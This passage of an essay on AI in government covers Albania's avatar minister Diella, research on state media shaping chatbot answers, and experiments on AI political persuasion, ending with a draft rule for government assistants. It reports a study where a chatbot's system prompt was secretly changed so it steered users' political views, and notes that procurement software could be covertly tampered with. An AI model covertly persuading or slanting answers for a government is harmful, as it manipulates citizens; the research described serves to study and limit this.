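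It isn't publicly known who wrote the speech or whether a language model drafted any of it. The avatar delivered it in a video and was not answering questions from the chamber. Whoever wrote it, Rama had the video played, and the decree made him responsible for the virtual minister.

Opposition members banged on their tables until the speaker cut the debate short, and the session ended after 25 minutes. They boycotted the vote, and the programme passed with 82 votes in the 140-seat parliament. The opposition called Diella a "propaganda fantasy" and challenged the appointment in court. No ruling seems to have become public.

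Opposition members also believed the government would use Diella to hide corruption, but Semini notes they didn't explain how. Kayser-Bril suggests one possible method in *AI avatars have been in politics for a decade*, an article for AlgorithmWatch. Officials could alter the software or its training data to favour certain bidders, and outsiders who couldn't inspect the system would find no trace. Human approval and good records would make this harder. The danger arises only once the software handles real tenders.

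Artan Fuga, a communications professor, told DW that Rama had created "a second center of attention", so that the opposition debated an avatar instead of the government's legitimacy or programme. The opposition shares the blame, since its protest ended the session. But the government still got its programme through with almost no debate.

### Eighty-three "children"

In late October 2025 Rama told a conference in Berlin that Diella was "pregnant" with 83 children, each of which would assist a member of parliament. The assistants would take notes, tell members what they had missed and suggest how to react, according to IntelliNews' *Albania’s AI minister ‘pregnant’ with 83 children, PM says*. Rama said they were for "our parliament", which has 140 members. The Tribune, an Indian newspaper, reported that they were for the Socialist members only, which would explain why there were only 83.

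An assistant that tells a governing party's members how to respond in a debate does party work. If a state agency builds it and opposition members don't get one, public money gives one side an advantage, even if every suggestion is accurate and polite. It isn't clear who would pay for the assistants. The law firm McCarthy Tétrault wrote that the government expected them to work by the end of 2026. Nobody seems to have reported a launch by early December.

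### The actress's lawsuit

Bisha saw the cabinet presentation on television and at first laughed about it with her family. In February 2026 she went to the administrative court in Tirana. *World's first virtual minister in court in Albania* (Shehu, 2026) reports that she named Rama, the Council of Ministers, AKSHI and a private company that helped produce the avatar as defendants. Bisha wants €1 million in damages and asked the court to suspend the use of her face and voice until it rules.

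Bisha's lawyer argues that the contract covered only the portal's assistant. Elton Peppo, a law professor in Tirana, told Shehu that the case is mainly about personal data, and that using someone's image beyond the agreed purpose or period breaks Albanian law. By that reasoning, any use after the contract year ended would also need a new agreement. The government denies misusing her likeness. The director of its media agency called the claim unfounded but said Bisha had every right to bring it, according to Vox News' *The government reacts after actress Anila Bisha requested the suspension of "Diella"* (2026).

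The court scheduled a hearing on the suspension for 23 February. Its decision doesn't seem to be public, and IntelliNews mentioned no ruling when it covered the dispute in August.

Bisha's experience is the best evidence of how people understood the persona. Strangers call her "Minister Diella". "People who don't like the prime minister, now they also hate me," she said, according to The Star's *Albanian actor sues government for using her image as "AI minister"* (2026). She has a financial interest in describing the harm, and a few encounters in the street don't show what most people think. Still, one would expect the reaction she describes after a prime minister appoints a persona with her face to his cabinet.

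Even if the actress wins her case, it might do little to separate the assistant from politics, because the government could hire another actress under a contract that covers both roles. The American ruling on partisan email replies was similarly limited, since it protected the employees but not the people who read the messages.

### Promotion without praise

If Diella's answers on e-Albania contained no slogan, no thanks to Rama and no mention of his party, the assistant would pass any rule that covers only the text of answers. But a woman who asks for a birth certificate would still see and hear the figure that Rama presented as his minister. She can't easily avoid Diella, because hundreds of services run through the portal.

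Much of the speech to parliament would also comply with such a rule. In the extracts quoted in news reports, Diella defends its place in the government and promises to serve the people, but doesn't praise Rama. He benefited from having produced the world's first AI minister, and the news coverage mentioned him by name.

Bans on leaders' images would probably not cover the persona either, because the face is Bisha's. The persona is more like the H-shaped symbol in Teresina, which promoted the mayor only to people who knew his name. Albanians know whose minister Diella is, but an auditor who reads only the conversation logs could not see the connection.

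The persona also turned the portal's everyday work into political material. The government's page on Diella gives the numbers of interactions and documents, then calls its ministerial role a "bold step" for Albania, so people who only wanted a document from the portal helped build a minister's record. A business forum's web page, *Diella*, repeats nearly the same text.

Nobody has measured whether any of this made Rama more popular. It could have backfired, since a politician's opponents tend to dislike a persona tied to him too. That would harm the service, because an Albanian who distrusts Rama might then distrust correct advice about a certificate.

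### What the persona made visible

Rama presented the avatar as a symbol of his government's push for transparency and innovation. On this view, procurement is important but dull, and a minister with a face draws attention to its reform. Governments spend roughly a third of their money through procurement, and Albania needs to show progress against corruption to join the European Union. Gavin Hayman of the Open Contracting Partnership, a group that works with governments on procurement, told Pillay that Albania had made positive reforms in the previous year.

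The avatar attracted attention. In February 2026 the World Governments Summit in Dubai selected it from more than 1,500 entries for an award. Rama's promise of tenders without corruption also gave critics a standard to hold him to, which an unpublicized software project would not have done.

But the public saw much more of the minister than of the reform. To judge a procurement system, people need to know which tenders it handles, what it recommends and when officials overrule it. Hayman's colleague Georg Neumann said there had been "very little transparency" about what the AI was doing. AKSHI's director of AI told Pillay that the agency wanted everything to be as explainable as possible, but it hadn't clarified how citizens would get the explanations. The government could have shown people the reform without an avatar by publishing a list of tenders, with the software's advice next to the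 official's decision.

Romania had already presented an AI persona to the public before it had a working tool. In March 2023 its prime minister introduced "Ion", an AI adviser that was supposed to summarise what citizens wanted, in a live conversation that later turned out to be staged. Kayser-Bril reports that Ion's website had stopped responding by early 2025. Diella is a more substantial product because its help service works, but its procurement role also began with a public performance before there was a working tool.

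ABC Color's *Escándalo de corrupción salpica a Diella, la ministra creada con IA* (2026) noted that Diella's first anniversary as a minister was awkward for the government. Prosecutors accuse senior officials at AKSHI, the agency that built Diella, of rigging tenders for a criminal group in return for kickbacks, including cash hidden in wine boxes. They have charged the agency's director and deputy director, but there had been no indictments by August 2026. The suspect tenders don't include Diella's development, so the case isn't evidence against the software. But it weakens the claim that an avatar showed how seriously the government took corruption, because the alleged corruption was inside AKSHI itself and human prosecutors pursued it.

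Rama has since described Diella more modestly. In September 2026 he told the United Nations that Albania was the first country to bring AI into the structure of government, through Diella. But he added that no machine has democratic legitimacy and that every decision affecting the public needs a person "who can be called to answer", according to *Rama* (2026) in the Kosovan newspaper Zëri. That principle is sound, but an avatar's statement to parliament, "I am constitutional", is hard to reconcile with it.

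### Keeping the service apart from the politics

The government could have separated the minister from the assistant most simply by giving them different names, faces and voices. Rama could then have had his virtual minister, and people who wanted a certificate would have used a plain help service. Bisha's account of her contract implies that the government should have done this anyway. GOV.UK Chat is named after the website it searches, so it has little persona for a politician to promote.

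A new face wouldn't have been enough if ministers could use that one too. AKSHI would also have needed a rule that the assistant's persona appears only where it helps people use services. The rule would have allowed a video explaining how to apply for a passport, but not appearances at party meetings, parliamentary debates or political conferences. The agency's staff would also have needed a way to refuse requests from the prime minister's office, which is difficult when a decree puts the prime minister in charge of the virtual minister.

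The speech to parliament should have come from a person, by the standard Rama himself set at the United Nations. He could have read it himself or had an official present the procurement plan, and members could then have asked who would check the software's advice. As for the 83 assistants, parliament's administration could offer the same note-taking tool to all 140 members and leave it to the parties to advise their members on how to react.

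This separation would have brought the government less publicity, because an improvement to Albania's procurement software wouldn't have made headlines around the world. It wouldn't have made e-Albania any less useful to the people who use it, since the assistant can find a birth certificate just as well without being a minister.

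## How state media reaches an assistant's answers, and whether it moves readers

An assistant with a plain name and no face can still favour a government, because its answers depend on the text it learned from and the text it searches. Two papers from 2026 measured this using government-controlled news. *State media control influences large language models* (Waight, Yang and colleagues, Nature, May 2026) traced Chinese official text from web data into commercial chatbots. *The World as Viewed by 136 Countries* (Li, Haider and colleagues, 2026) tested what happens when a model searches state media before it answers. Neither paper studied slogans or government assistants, so both apply only by analogy.

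### Official text in the training data

State-coordinated media is news text that a government has scripted or selected for publication. Waight and colleagues used two collections from China, one of 530,694 newspaper articles that follow central government scripts and one of 198,872 articles from Xuexi Qiangguo, an app that teaches Xi Jinping Thought. They searched for this text in CulturaX, a public collection of web pages for training language models. They counted two documents as a match if the documents shared so many five-word sequences that one had probably copied the other, or both had copied a common source.

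About 3.1 million of the 189 million Chinese-language documents, or 1.64%, matched state media text. The rate was about the same for pages about football or the weather, but it ranged from 3.28% to 23.98% for pages naming political leaders and institutions. A model trained on this collection therefore learns about China's leaders partly from text their own government wrote.

*State media control impacts the output of U.S.-based LLMs*, the researchers' account for general readers in Good Authority, highlights that official text was 41 times as common as Chinese Wikipedia. That comparison exaggerates the gap, because it counts copies of official text anywhere on the web but only Wikipedia's own pages. When the researchers searched for copied Wikipedia text the same way, official text was 12 times as common.

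Only 12% of the matching documents came from a known government or news site. The rest had spread to other websites, so a developer who excluded those sites would still collect most of the text.

OpenAI and Anthropic don't publish their training data, so the researchers tested the companies' models indirectly. They chose 1,000 twenty-word phrases typical of state-coordinated media, gave each model the first ten words of each phrase, and checked whether it produced the rest almost exactly. The models completed between 3% and nearly 10% of the phrases, at least as often as they completed common phrases from ordinary Chinese web pages.

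This test is the most relevant to slogans because it concerns official wording, not just favourable opinion. Citizens will rarely type the first ten words of an official phrase into a public assistant, but an official drafting a speech might, and a staff-facing assistant could then finish the sentence in the party's words.

### What extra official text does to a model

A model can contain official text without that text affecting its answers. To test for an effect, Waight and colleagues trained copies of Meta's Llama 2 on additional Chinese text. They chose Llama 2 partly because its original training included very little Chinese. One copy was trained on government-scripted articles, another on unscripted articles on similar topics from state-controlled media, and a third on ordinary Chinese web pages. They then trained all the copies in the same way to answer questions.

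GPT-4o judged whether each copy or the original model gave the more favourable answer to each of 144 questions about China. If the extra text had made no difference, the copy would have given the more favourable answer about half the time. After only 6,400 scripted articles, it did so almost 80% of the time. Unscripted news and ordinary web pages also made answers more favourable, but by less. So some of the effect comes from learning more Chinese of any kind, and the scripts add to it.

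The researchers asked in Chinese whether China was an autocracy. The original model and the copy trained on ordinary web pages both said it was. The copy trained on 64,000 scripted articles said China was a democratic country whose system "fully reflects people's democracy". This answer voices the slogan rather than reporting it, because it presents the party's phrase as fact.

The 80% figure doesn't predict how ChatGPT or Claude would behave. Llama 2 was given the scripted articles near the end of its training, and more recent training text tends to influence a model more. A commercial model is trained on the same articles mixed in with an enormous amount of other text.

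### The same question in two languages

The extra training changed Llama 2's answers more in Chinese than in English. If commercial models have learned from the same kind of text, they should also describe China's government more favourably in Chinese.

Waight and colleagues tested this on GPT-3.5 with 70 questions about Chinese leaders, institutions and politics, each asked in both languages. They translated the answers so that each pair was in one language, and nine research assistants chose the more favourable answer without knowing which language each question had been asked in. They chose the answer to the Chinese question 75.3% of the time. For 191 questions about other subjects, the figure was 52.8%, close to chance, so the model wasn't just more positive about everything in Chinese.

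The researchers repeated the comparison with more models, using a language model as the judge. The answer to the Chinese question won 72.6% of the time for GPT-3.5 and 84.0% for GPT-4o. It won 68.8% of the time for Anthropic's Claude Sonnet and 88.2% for the larger Claude Opus, so using a bigger model evidently doesn't remove the problem.

The researchers got the same result with real users' questions that mentioned Xi or the Communist Party, taken from two Chinese question-and-answer sites and from WildChat, a collection of ChatGPT conversations. They then sorted a sample of the political requests in WildChat by purpose. Half were for text for school essays or work tasks, and 30% were for information or opinions. Assistants for government staff do the same kind of writing, so a slant in the model could reach official documents even if nobody asked it about politics directly.

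China could be a special case, so the researchers compared 37 other countries. They picked countries that are home to at least 70% of their national language's speakers, because local media probably supply much of the political text in that language that models are trained on. Four models answered 4,941 questions, about 134 per country, in English and in the national language. In countries with little press freedom, the models tended to be more favourable to the government in the national language than in English. In the freest countries, the difference was small or went the other way. The pattern disappeared when the questions were about China or the United States instead of the language's home country.

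### Why no single test is decisive

Waight and colleagues write that none of their evidence is decisive on its own, because each result has other possible explanations. The count of matching pages covers public data, which may differ from what OpenAI and Anthropic use. The completed phrases show that official text probably got into the companies' models, but not that it changed any answer about politics. The Llama 2 experiment shows cause and effect, but in a small model under artificial conditions.

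The gap between Chinese and English answers appears in commercial models, but it might come from Chinese writers who sincerely like their government, or from English-language journalists who are especially critical of it. The comparison between countries shows only a correlation, and press freedom tends to go with wealth and other factors that affect what people write online.

The researchers argue that state control of the media explains all six results together better than any rival explanation. That is a good argument that some influence exists, but it gives little indication of how large the influence is. Measuring that would require training a commercial model twice, with and without the official text, and comparing the two versions.

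State media can reach an assistant's answers without a government planning it. Good Authority reports no evidence that governments had tried to influence models, though the researchers expect them to try.

### The same tests on newer models

Waight and colleagues collected the commercial models' answers between November 2023 and early 2025. Companies had largely retired those models by the time the paper appeared, so the researchers reran the phrase test, the Chinese-English comparison and the comparison between countries, and put the results on a companion website.

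In the site's *Model Audit*, all nine newer models, including GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Grok 4.3, were more favourable to China's leaders and institutions in Chinese than in English. The pattern across countries also held. The less press freedom a country had, the more favourable the answers tended to be in its language compared with English. Messing, the co-author who built the site, reports a correlation of −0.89, where −1 would be a perfect inverse relationship. The site doesn't cover models released since then.

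A comparison between languages can mislead when a model's answers are favourable in both. DeepSeek V4 Pro's English answers about China were already very favourable, and one described the political system with the official phrase "whole-process people's democracy". Its Chinese answer was the more favourable one in only 59% of pairs, which makes the model look fairly balanced by this measure. *Cross-Model Audit* compared different models in the same language and found that DeepSeek V4 Pro was the most favourable to China in both languages, with about 40 times the average model's odds of giving the more favourable answer.

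The newer tests also leave out questions that a model refused to answer in either language. DeepSeek V4 Pro refused 33.6% of the questions in the *Cross-National Audit*, and GPT-5.5 refused 2.5%. Leaving these questions out could hide some of the bias, since the Chinese chatbots in Zhang's test refused questions that invited criticism of Xi.

Messing also reports that newer models complete official phrases far more often than older ones. Some of that increase probably comes from changes in the test. According to *Memorization Evidence*, only the newer models were told to continue the text without comment, and they could write up to four times as much. The scoring now accepts the expected words anywhere in the answer, so a longer answer has more chances to match. But these changes don't affect the comparison within each model, and newer models still complete official phrases at least as often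 as ordinary ones.

### Searching state media before answering

Training data affects a model only when a company trains a new version, but a document can affect retrieval as soon as it enters the collection an assistant searches. To study both routes, Li and colleagues built WorldStateMedia, a dataset of 118 million articles from state media in 136 countries and 114 languages, extracted from FineWeb, a large collection of web text for training language models. They count both government-controlled outlets and editorially independent public broadcasters, such as the BBC, as state media.

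Controlled outlets' share of the state media pages in the English web data rose from 39% in 2013 to 93% by 2025. The rise was steepest from late 2024, mainly because independent publishers blocked the programs that collect web pages. State media of all kinds still made up only about 0.2% to 0.6% of English pages.

The share is much larger in some languages with little other text online. State media supply 17.8% of the Uyghur pages and 7.8% of the Belarusian ones. In Arabic, a much bigger language, they supply 5.3%, mostly from government-controlled outlets, so an Arabic-speaking government that buys a model may get one trained on a good deal of official news. But a large share doesn't always mean government control. In Norwegian Nynorsk, one of Norway's two written standards, the share is 7.7%, all of it from independent outlets.

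The figure for Chinese is 0.2%, far below the 1.64% that Waight and colleagues found. Li and colleagues counted only pages on state media websites, while Waight and colleagues also counted copies of official text on other sites.

For the retrieval experiment, Li and colleagues used 720 questions about 251 disputed territories, such as Crimea. They asked a model, in English and in the claimants' languages, which claimant country each territory belonged to. Before the model answered, software fetched the state media articles closest in meaning to the question.

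The researchers varied which articles the software could fetch. In some runs, a question in Russian retrieved only Russian outlets, and in others it drew on the outlets of every claimant. The articles were either in English, which the researchers treated as writing for foreigners, or in the countries' own languages. With four models, this made 16 settings. The researchers scored the answers in three ways:

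- agreement with the reference, or how often the English answer named the same country as a reference taken from Wikipedia
- consistency, or how often the answers to one question agreed across languages
- geopolitical bias, or how much agreement with the reference differed between the language of the country controlling the territory and the languages of the other claimants

Compared with not searching at all, searching state media lowered the models' agreement with the reference in 8 of the 16 settings, made little difference in 6 and raised it in 2. When the models searched Wikipedia instead, agreement rose in 7 of 8 settings. The state media result is more informative, because the reference also came from Wikipedia, which gave Wikipedia searches an advantage.

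Geopolitical bias was worst when a model read only one country's English-language outlets. In that case, the bias measure rose above 100% for two of the models, Llama 3.1 8B and Command-R. When answering Arabic questions, models were on average more biased if they used a country's English articles than if they used its Arabic ones. The English articles may be more slanted, or models may follow English text more readily. The researchers think both are likely but didn't measure them separately.

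Drawing on every claimant's outlets made all four models' answers less biased and more consistent across languages, but it also produced the lowest agreement with the Wikipedia reference.

The other two models were GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini, and all four date from 2024. Li and colleagues chose them so they could compare the results with their earlier work, and left newer models to a later study. A newer model might be better at recognising a partisan source, so these effects could be quite different in size today.

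Questions about territory are also only a stand-in for slogans. They are easy to test because each answer has to name one country, which software can check against a list. An answer about a pension that included "Thanks to President Vale" could get a perfect score on all three measures, because the phrase doesn't contradict any fact about the pension. The experiment shows that retrieved articles can change the factual claims in a model's answers. Changing the phrasing is probably easier, but the researchers didn't test that.

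### An assistant that searches press releases

Much like a model that reads one country's outlets, an assistant that searches its own government's press releases gets documents that all take the same side. If a release claims that President Vale's reform helped every pensioner, the assistant may repeat the claim as fact.

Leaving press releases out of an assistant's sources, as GOV.UK Chat seems to do, should help, though nobody has tested this in an experiment. Adding the opposition's press releases seems worse. In the territory experiment, mixing rival sources made answers less biased but also less accurate, and a citizen asking about a pension needs the correct amount more than a balance of party claims.

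Many governments publish English pages for investors and tourists, often in a more promotional style than their pages for residents. An assistant in the Gulf might use one of these English pages to answer a question in Arabic. If the result for state media also applies to government pages, the agency should prefer pages in the language of the question when both versions exist.

The Washington think tank FDD (2026) found that chatbots that search the open web often send users to state media. This happens because state media are free, while many large Western newspapers charge readers and block AI companies' crawlers. An agency that lets its assistant search the web to get more independent sources may therefore get state media instead.

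An assistant's model may have learned from thousands of press releases, even if the assistant never retrieves one. Waight and colleagues expect an institution's influence on a model to be strongest when the institution publishes a great deal, words its main ideas consistently and writes in a language with few other sources. Slogans meet the second condition because press offices want everyone to repeat them exactly. An agency can tell the model to rely only on retrieved pages, as the GOV.UK team does, but it can't remove what the model has learned.

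It can be difficult to tell afterwards whether state media reached an answer through the model itself or through search. Gazzetta's *The engine behind the answer*, an audit of how models answer questions about Iran in Persian, replaced an earlier version that had accidentally mixed different search arrangements. One part of the new audit requires each model to use its own company's search tool, and the test stops with an error if that tool isn't available. An agency that finds praise in its assistant's answers would need a similar check, because changing the model won't help if the praise came from search.

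Official text in training data can also be useful. Waight and colleagues also looked at vaccination schedules, which differ between countries, and found signs that public health bodies influence models in the same way. A pension office has good reason to publish its rules clearly and for free, so that chatbots get them right. This becomes a problem when the same pages also thank the president, because chatbots may learn the praise along with the rules.

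### What default summaries do to opinions

State media can change opinions when people watch it directly. *Foreign influencer operations* (2026) cites an experiment in 19 countries in which videos from CGTN, a Chinese state broadcaster, shifted attitudes towards China. An assistant's reader may get the same message without the broadcaster's logo, within an answer that looks neutral.

Shu, Karell and colleagues (2026), in *How latent and prompting biases in AI-generated historical narratives influence opinions*, tested the effect of answers that nobody had designed to persuade. The team, based mainly at Yale, gave 1,912 Americans summaries of the 1919 general strike in Seattle and of student protests in 1968 over the place of ethnic minorities in university teaching. Some read text from Wikipedia, and others read a GPT-4o summary, which was either the model's default version or one with a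 deliberate liberal or conservative slant. All were factually accurate.

Participants then rated their views on related issues, such as whether strikes are appropriate, from 1 (extremely conservative) to 5 (extremely liberal). The average was 3.47 after the Wikipedia text and 3.57 after the default AI summary, a difference of 0.14 standard deviations. A standard deviation measures how widely people's answers vary. The liberal summaries moved opinions by 0.28 standard deviations and the conservative ones by 0.13 in the other direction.

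The result for default summaries is fairly weak. The researchers found no clear effect among liberals, moderates or conservatives when they analyzed each group separately, and they tested only two events and one model. But the study shows that a slant can influence readers without any false statement.

A summary's placement may also affect how much it influences readers. *AI summaries in online search influence users' attitudes* (2025) reports an experiment in which 2,004 people viewed mock search results on debated issues, with or without an AI summary. Those who saw a summary reported attitudes, intentions and policy preferences closer to its stance than those who didn't. Summaries at the top of the page changed attitudes more than summaries in the middle. In a chat window, the answer is usually all there is to read, so any slant in it is displayed prominently.

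### What chatbots achieve when they argue openly

Chatbots move opinions much more when they are told to persuade. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) reports the largest set of experiments, in which 76,977 British adults each talked with one of 19 models about one of 707 political issues. Models told only to be as persuasive as possible moved opinions by 8.3 points on a 100-point scale, compared with people who had no such conversation. Telling the models to use facts and evidence raised this to 10.6 points. A month after people talked with GPT-4o, 36% to 42% of the original effect remained.

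Some of the details suggest that a slogan would be much less persuasive. Persuasion increased by about 0.3 points for each additional factual claim a model made, and "Thanks to President Vale" contains almost no information. Conversation with GPT-4o was also 41% more persuasive than reading a 200-word message it had written, which changed people's opinions by roughly 7 points. Even that message was a sustained argument, unlike a line of thanks in an answer about pensions.

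The instructions and training methods that made models more persuasive also made them less accurate. A government that trained its assistant to persuade people about the pension reform might therefore cause it to explain the pension less accurately.

*Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues* (Lin, Czarnek and colleagues, 2025) is closer to the case of leader-centred messages because it studied named politicians. The researchers assigned people to talk with a chatbot that supported one of the two main candidates in an American, Canadian or Polish election. Bailey and Torres report in *AI Chatbots Are Reshaping Political Persuasion* (2025) that about six minutes with the chatbot for Kamala Harris moved likely Trump voters 3.9 points towards her on a 100-point scale. Participants knew that the AI would try to persuade them (Nature Asia, 2025), so the effect didn't depend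 on hiding the purpose.

Researchers disagree about how chatbots compare with other kinds of campaigning. Lin and colleagues found that chatbots had larger effects than video advertisements usually do. *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose* (2025) compared a chatbot directly with campaign videos of 30 to 60 seconds on policy issues and found no evidence that the chatbot was more persuasive. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026) found that AI was more persuasive than skilled, well-paid humans across 18,978 conversations. *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (2026) found that the effects can extend to behaviour, including donations.

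### A passing mention in an ordinary answer

These experiments put people into a political conversation, which someone renewing a passport hasn't asked for. The closest test of a political message in everyday answers is *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla, 2026). The researchers built a chatbot and paid 3,160 American voters to use it for tasks such as planning trips and checking facts.

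After four weeks, the researchers secretly changed the chatbot's system prompt for some users so that the chatbot argued against each user's view on universal basic income, a regular government payment to everyone. They instructed it to raise the subject in passing, at most once in a relevant conversation, and only where it fitted naturally. Other users kept the normal chatbot for the same eight weeks, and some of them then had one conversation in which a chatbot openly argued against their view.

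Eight weeks of passing mentions moved attitudes by 0.034 standard deviations, and the one open conversation moved them by 0.36, about ten times as much. The passing mentions changed the share of people who would have voted for a payment of $1,500 a month by about 1 percentage point, which could easily be chance. The open conversation changed it by 21 points.

| Experiment | What people read or discussed | Change in opinion |
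|---|---|---|
| Shu and colleagues | Default AI summary instead of Wikipedia | 0.14 standard deviations |
| Shu and colleagues | AI summary with a deliberate liberal slant | 0.28 standard deviations |
| Velez and colleagues | Passing mentions over eight weeks | 0.034 standard deviations |
| Velez and colleagues | One openly persuasive conversation | 0.36 standard deviations |
| Hackenburg and colleagues | Conversation with a chatbot told to use facts and evidence | 10.6 points out of 100 |
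| Lin and colleagues | Conversation with a chatbot supporting Harris (likely Trump voters) | 3.9 points out of 100 |

The effect was small partly because the subject seldom came up, even though the researchers had added suggested topics and an economics story to the app to create more openings. The chatbot mentioned basic income in only about 3.4% of conversations, and 40% of the users who were meant to get the messages never saw one.

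A government assistant wouldn't have this difficulty, because one instruction can put the president's reform into every answer about pensions. But the rarity of the messages explains only part of the result. Velez and colleagues estimated that the effect on people who got the message was only 0.068 standard deviations. Users whose earlier conversations had offered more openings for the message got more than twice as many messages as those with the fewest, yet their opinions changed no more.

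That last comparison covers a narrow range, from an average of 0.8 persuasive conversations to 1.9, so it can't show the effect of seeing the same line fifty times in a year. The effect was larger, at about 0.1 standard deviations, among people who had an opening for the subject within a day of the final survey. The researchers warn against treating this as cause and effect, but it fits the idea that the effect of a passing mention fades quickly.

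Opinions of a sitting president are probably harder to change than opinions of basic income, which the researchers chose because few Americans have firm views on it. Thanking President Vale would therefore probably persuade even fewer people. But users may trust an official pension service more than an unfamiliar app, and a government could fine-tune its model to persuade more effectively than a system prompt can. Judging from these experiments, one line of praise probably has a very small effect on what a reader thinks of the leader. Velez and colleagues note that even small effects could matter in a close election, and a national assistant reaches far more people than their chatbot did. None of these experiments measured whether praise repeated everywhere makes a government look strong, which is how Huang thinks crude slogans work.

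Users who received the passing mentions also rated the chatbot as more biased, by 0.12 standard deviations, and were less willing to keep using it or recommend it. A company would lose customers this way, and a pension office could lose its users' trust.

It isn't clear how much a label would help. *The persuasive power of large language models* (2026) found that a chatbot changed opinions about equally whether participants believed the model was American or Chinese, so people don't necessarily discount an argument because of where it comes from. *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion* (2026) found that a short warning before the conversation did make people harder to persuade, but that warning prepared them for a chatbot that would argue with them. A note that the ministry requires one sentence of praise in an answer about pensions would appear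 beside a message most readers hardly notice, and might draw their attention to it.

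## A draft rule for government assistants, and ways to train it

None of the eight cases produced a rule about slogans in an assistant's answers, but each one deals with part of the problem.

| Case | Who speaks | What the rules forbid | Who checks | Remedy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Publicity laws in India, Brazil and Mexico | Governments, at public expense | Promoting a politician | Courts and election authorities | Court orders; in Mexico, a finding against the official responsible |
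| US Education Department emails | The department, under its employees' names | Making employees speak for a party | A federal judge | An order to remove the text |
| GOV.UK Chat | The assistant, in the government's name | Party political publicity and building a minister's image | Officials, then the Civil Service Commission | A complaint by an official, but not by a citizen |
| US procurement rule | Models that companies sell to agencies | Partisan judgments that developers build in | The agency that buys the model | Ending the contract |
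| China's rules | Registered models in government offices | Content that harms the state's image, among other risks | Assessors and the regulator | Refusing registration; nothing against praise |
| ChatGPT for the UAE | A model adapted for a government | Deception and targeted manipulation | The AI company | The company can refuse the work |
| Diella | An avatar that the prime minister controls | No clear rule on personas | A court, in the actress's lawsuit | Damages and a suspension, if she wins |
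| State media in training and search | Models that repeat official text | Nothing | Outside researchers | None |

Most of these rules depend on who wrote the words or paid for them. They work badly when an assistant copies praise from an old press release, because nobody decided to put it in the answer. The remedies also tend to be available to someone other than the reader, such as an employee or the agency that bought the model. A rule for assistants should therefore apply to the answer, regardless of how the words got there.

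### The rule

The following draft is a new proposal based on these cases. No government or AI company has adopted it. A government assistant should:

- use the legal name of a law, programme, office or place where the user needs it, and only as a name
- report a slogan or political claim when a user asks about it, with its source and the evidence for and against it
- add no slogan, and no praise or blame for a leader or party, to an answer about a service
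- judge all leaders by one standard, whatever their party and whether or not they are in office
- help staff draft with programme slogans when they ask for them, but flag party slogans
- show users, in the answer itself, any wording that the agency requires

GOV.UK's editors already keep slogans out of guidance pages, and the ban on added slogans applies the same practice to assistants. The ban also covers state mottos, even though they are the least partisan kind. Someone renewing a French passport doesn't need "Liberty, Equality, Fraternity" in the reply, and the agency can still display the motto at the top of the web page, as it would on a letterhead.

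The requirement to label the agency's wording is adapted from OpenAI's promise to label information it adds to ChatGPT's answers for a particular country. It is meant for cases where a law or a minister overrides the ban on added slogans, but labeling a slogan doesn't make adding it a good idea. The label has to be next to the agency's sentence, not in a published system prompt, and an agency that finds the label embarrassing can remove the sentence.

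The rule covers only words, so it would not have kept Diella's face and voice out of parliament. An agency needs to decide separately on its assistant's persona.

### A refused benefit, drug prices and a press release

Suppose President Vale's housing ministry has refused a tenant's claim for a rent subsidy, and the tenant asks the ministry's assistant what she can do. A good reply is "You can appeal within 30 days of the date on your letter. Fill in the appeal form and attach your last three payslips." A bad reply puts "President Vale's Homes for All plan is helping thousands of families like yours" before the same steps. The sentence about the plan may be true, but it doesn't help her appeal, and it is tactless because the plan has just failed to help her. If Homes for All is the subsidy's legal name, the assistant can use it once so that she picks the right form.

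"Did the president lower drug prices?" is harder, because the user has asked about a leader and a bare refusal would be unhelpful. PBS News' *Trump is taking credit for sharply declining drug prices* (2026) reports that US prescription drug prices fell 3.1% in the year to July 2026, the steepest fall since 1963. Only the cause is disputed. The White House's *President Trump Delivers Largest Prescription Drug Price Drop in Over 60 Years* (2026) credits the fall to the president's deals with drug companies and to TrumpRx, a government website where patients pay cash for medicines. It adds, "No previous Administration achieved this."

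Economists instead think Medicare's price negotiations, under a law President Biden signed in 2022, probably caused most of the decline, according to *Biden’s favor to Trump on cheaper drug prices* (Swenson, 2026). *Trump Claims Credit for Drug Price Decline. Experts Say It’s More Complicated* (Cuno-Booth, 2026) also reports that experts doubt the deals and TrumpRx had much effect on overall prices.

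The deals may still have done some good. Semuels (2026) explains in *What Trump's Most-Favored-Nation Deal Means for Drug Prices* that 26 companies have agreed to charge Medicaid, the public health programme for people on low incomes, the prices other rich countries pay. Most Medicaid patients already pay very little for drugs, so the savings go mainly to state and federal budgets. One estimate put the savings from the 17 companies that signed earlier at $8.6 billion a year, though one of the researchers behind it expects them to fade as companies raise their prices abroad.

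A good reply could say this in four sentences: "Prescription drug prices fell 3.1% in the year to July 2026, the steepest fall since 1963. The White House credits President Trump's deals with drug companies and the TrumpRx website. Economists think Medicare's price negotiations, under a law President Biden signed in 2022, probably explain most of the fall. The deals mainly reduce what Medicaid pays, so they may save public money without changing what most patients pay."

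"Yes, President Trump has delivered the largest drop in over 60 years" would be a bad reply. Its figure is about right, but it presents the White House's explanation as fact. An assistant that searched only official releases could easily give this reply. "No, he is taking credit for Biden's work" would be just as bad, because it presents a probable explanation as certain and ignores the savings to Medicaid. The assistant should give much the same answer when someone asks whether Biden lowered drug prices, so that it judges both presidents by one standard.

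A service assistant with a narrow remit may decline the question, as GOV.UK Chat probably would. If it does, it should also decline to say whether the president's predecessor raised drug prices.

Suppose a British press officer in 2021 asked an assistant to write a press release announcing a grant from the Levelling Up Fund for a town's library. The officer's notes included the phrases "levelling up" and "Get Brexit Done". Both appeared in the Conservative Party's 2019 election campaign, but by 2021 "levelling up" was also the name of a government policy.

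A good draft gives the amount and the opening date in plain sentences and puts "levelling up" in the minister's quotation, where readers can see whose phrase it is. The assistant leaves out "Get Brexit Done" and tells the officer that it was a Conservative campaign slogan and that official publicity must not be party political. A draft that used both phrases without comment would be bad. Refusing to write "levelling up" would also be bad, because promoting the policy is part of the officer's job.

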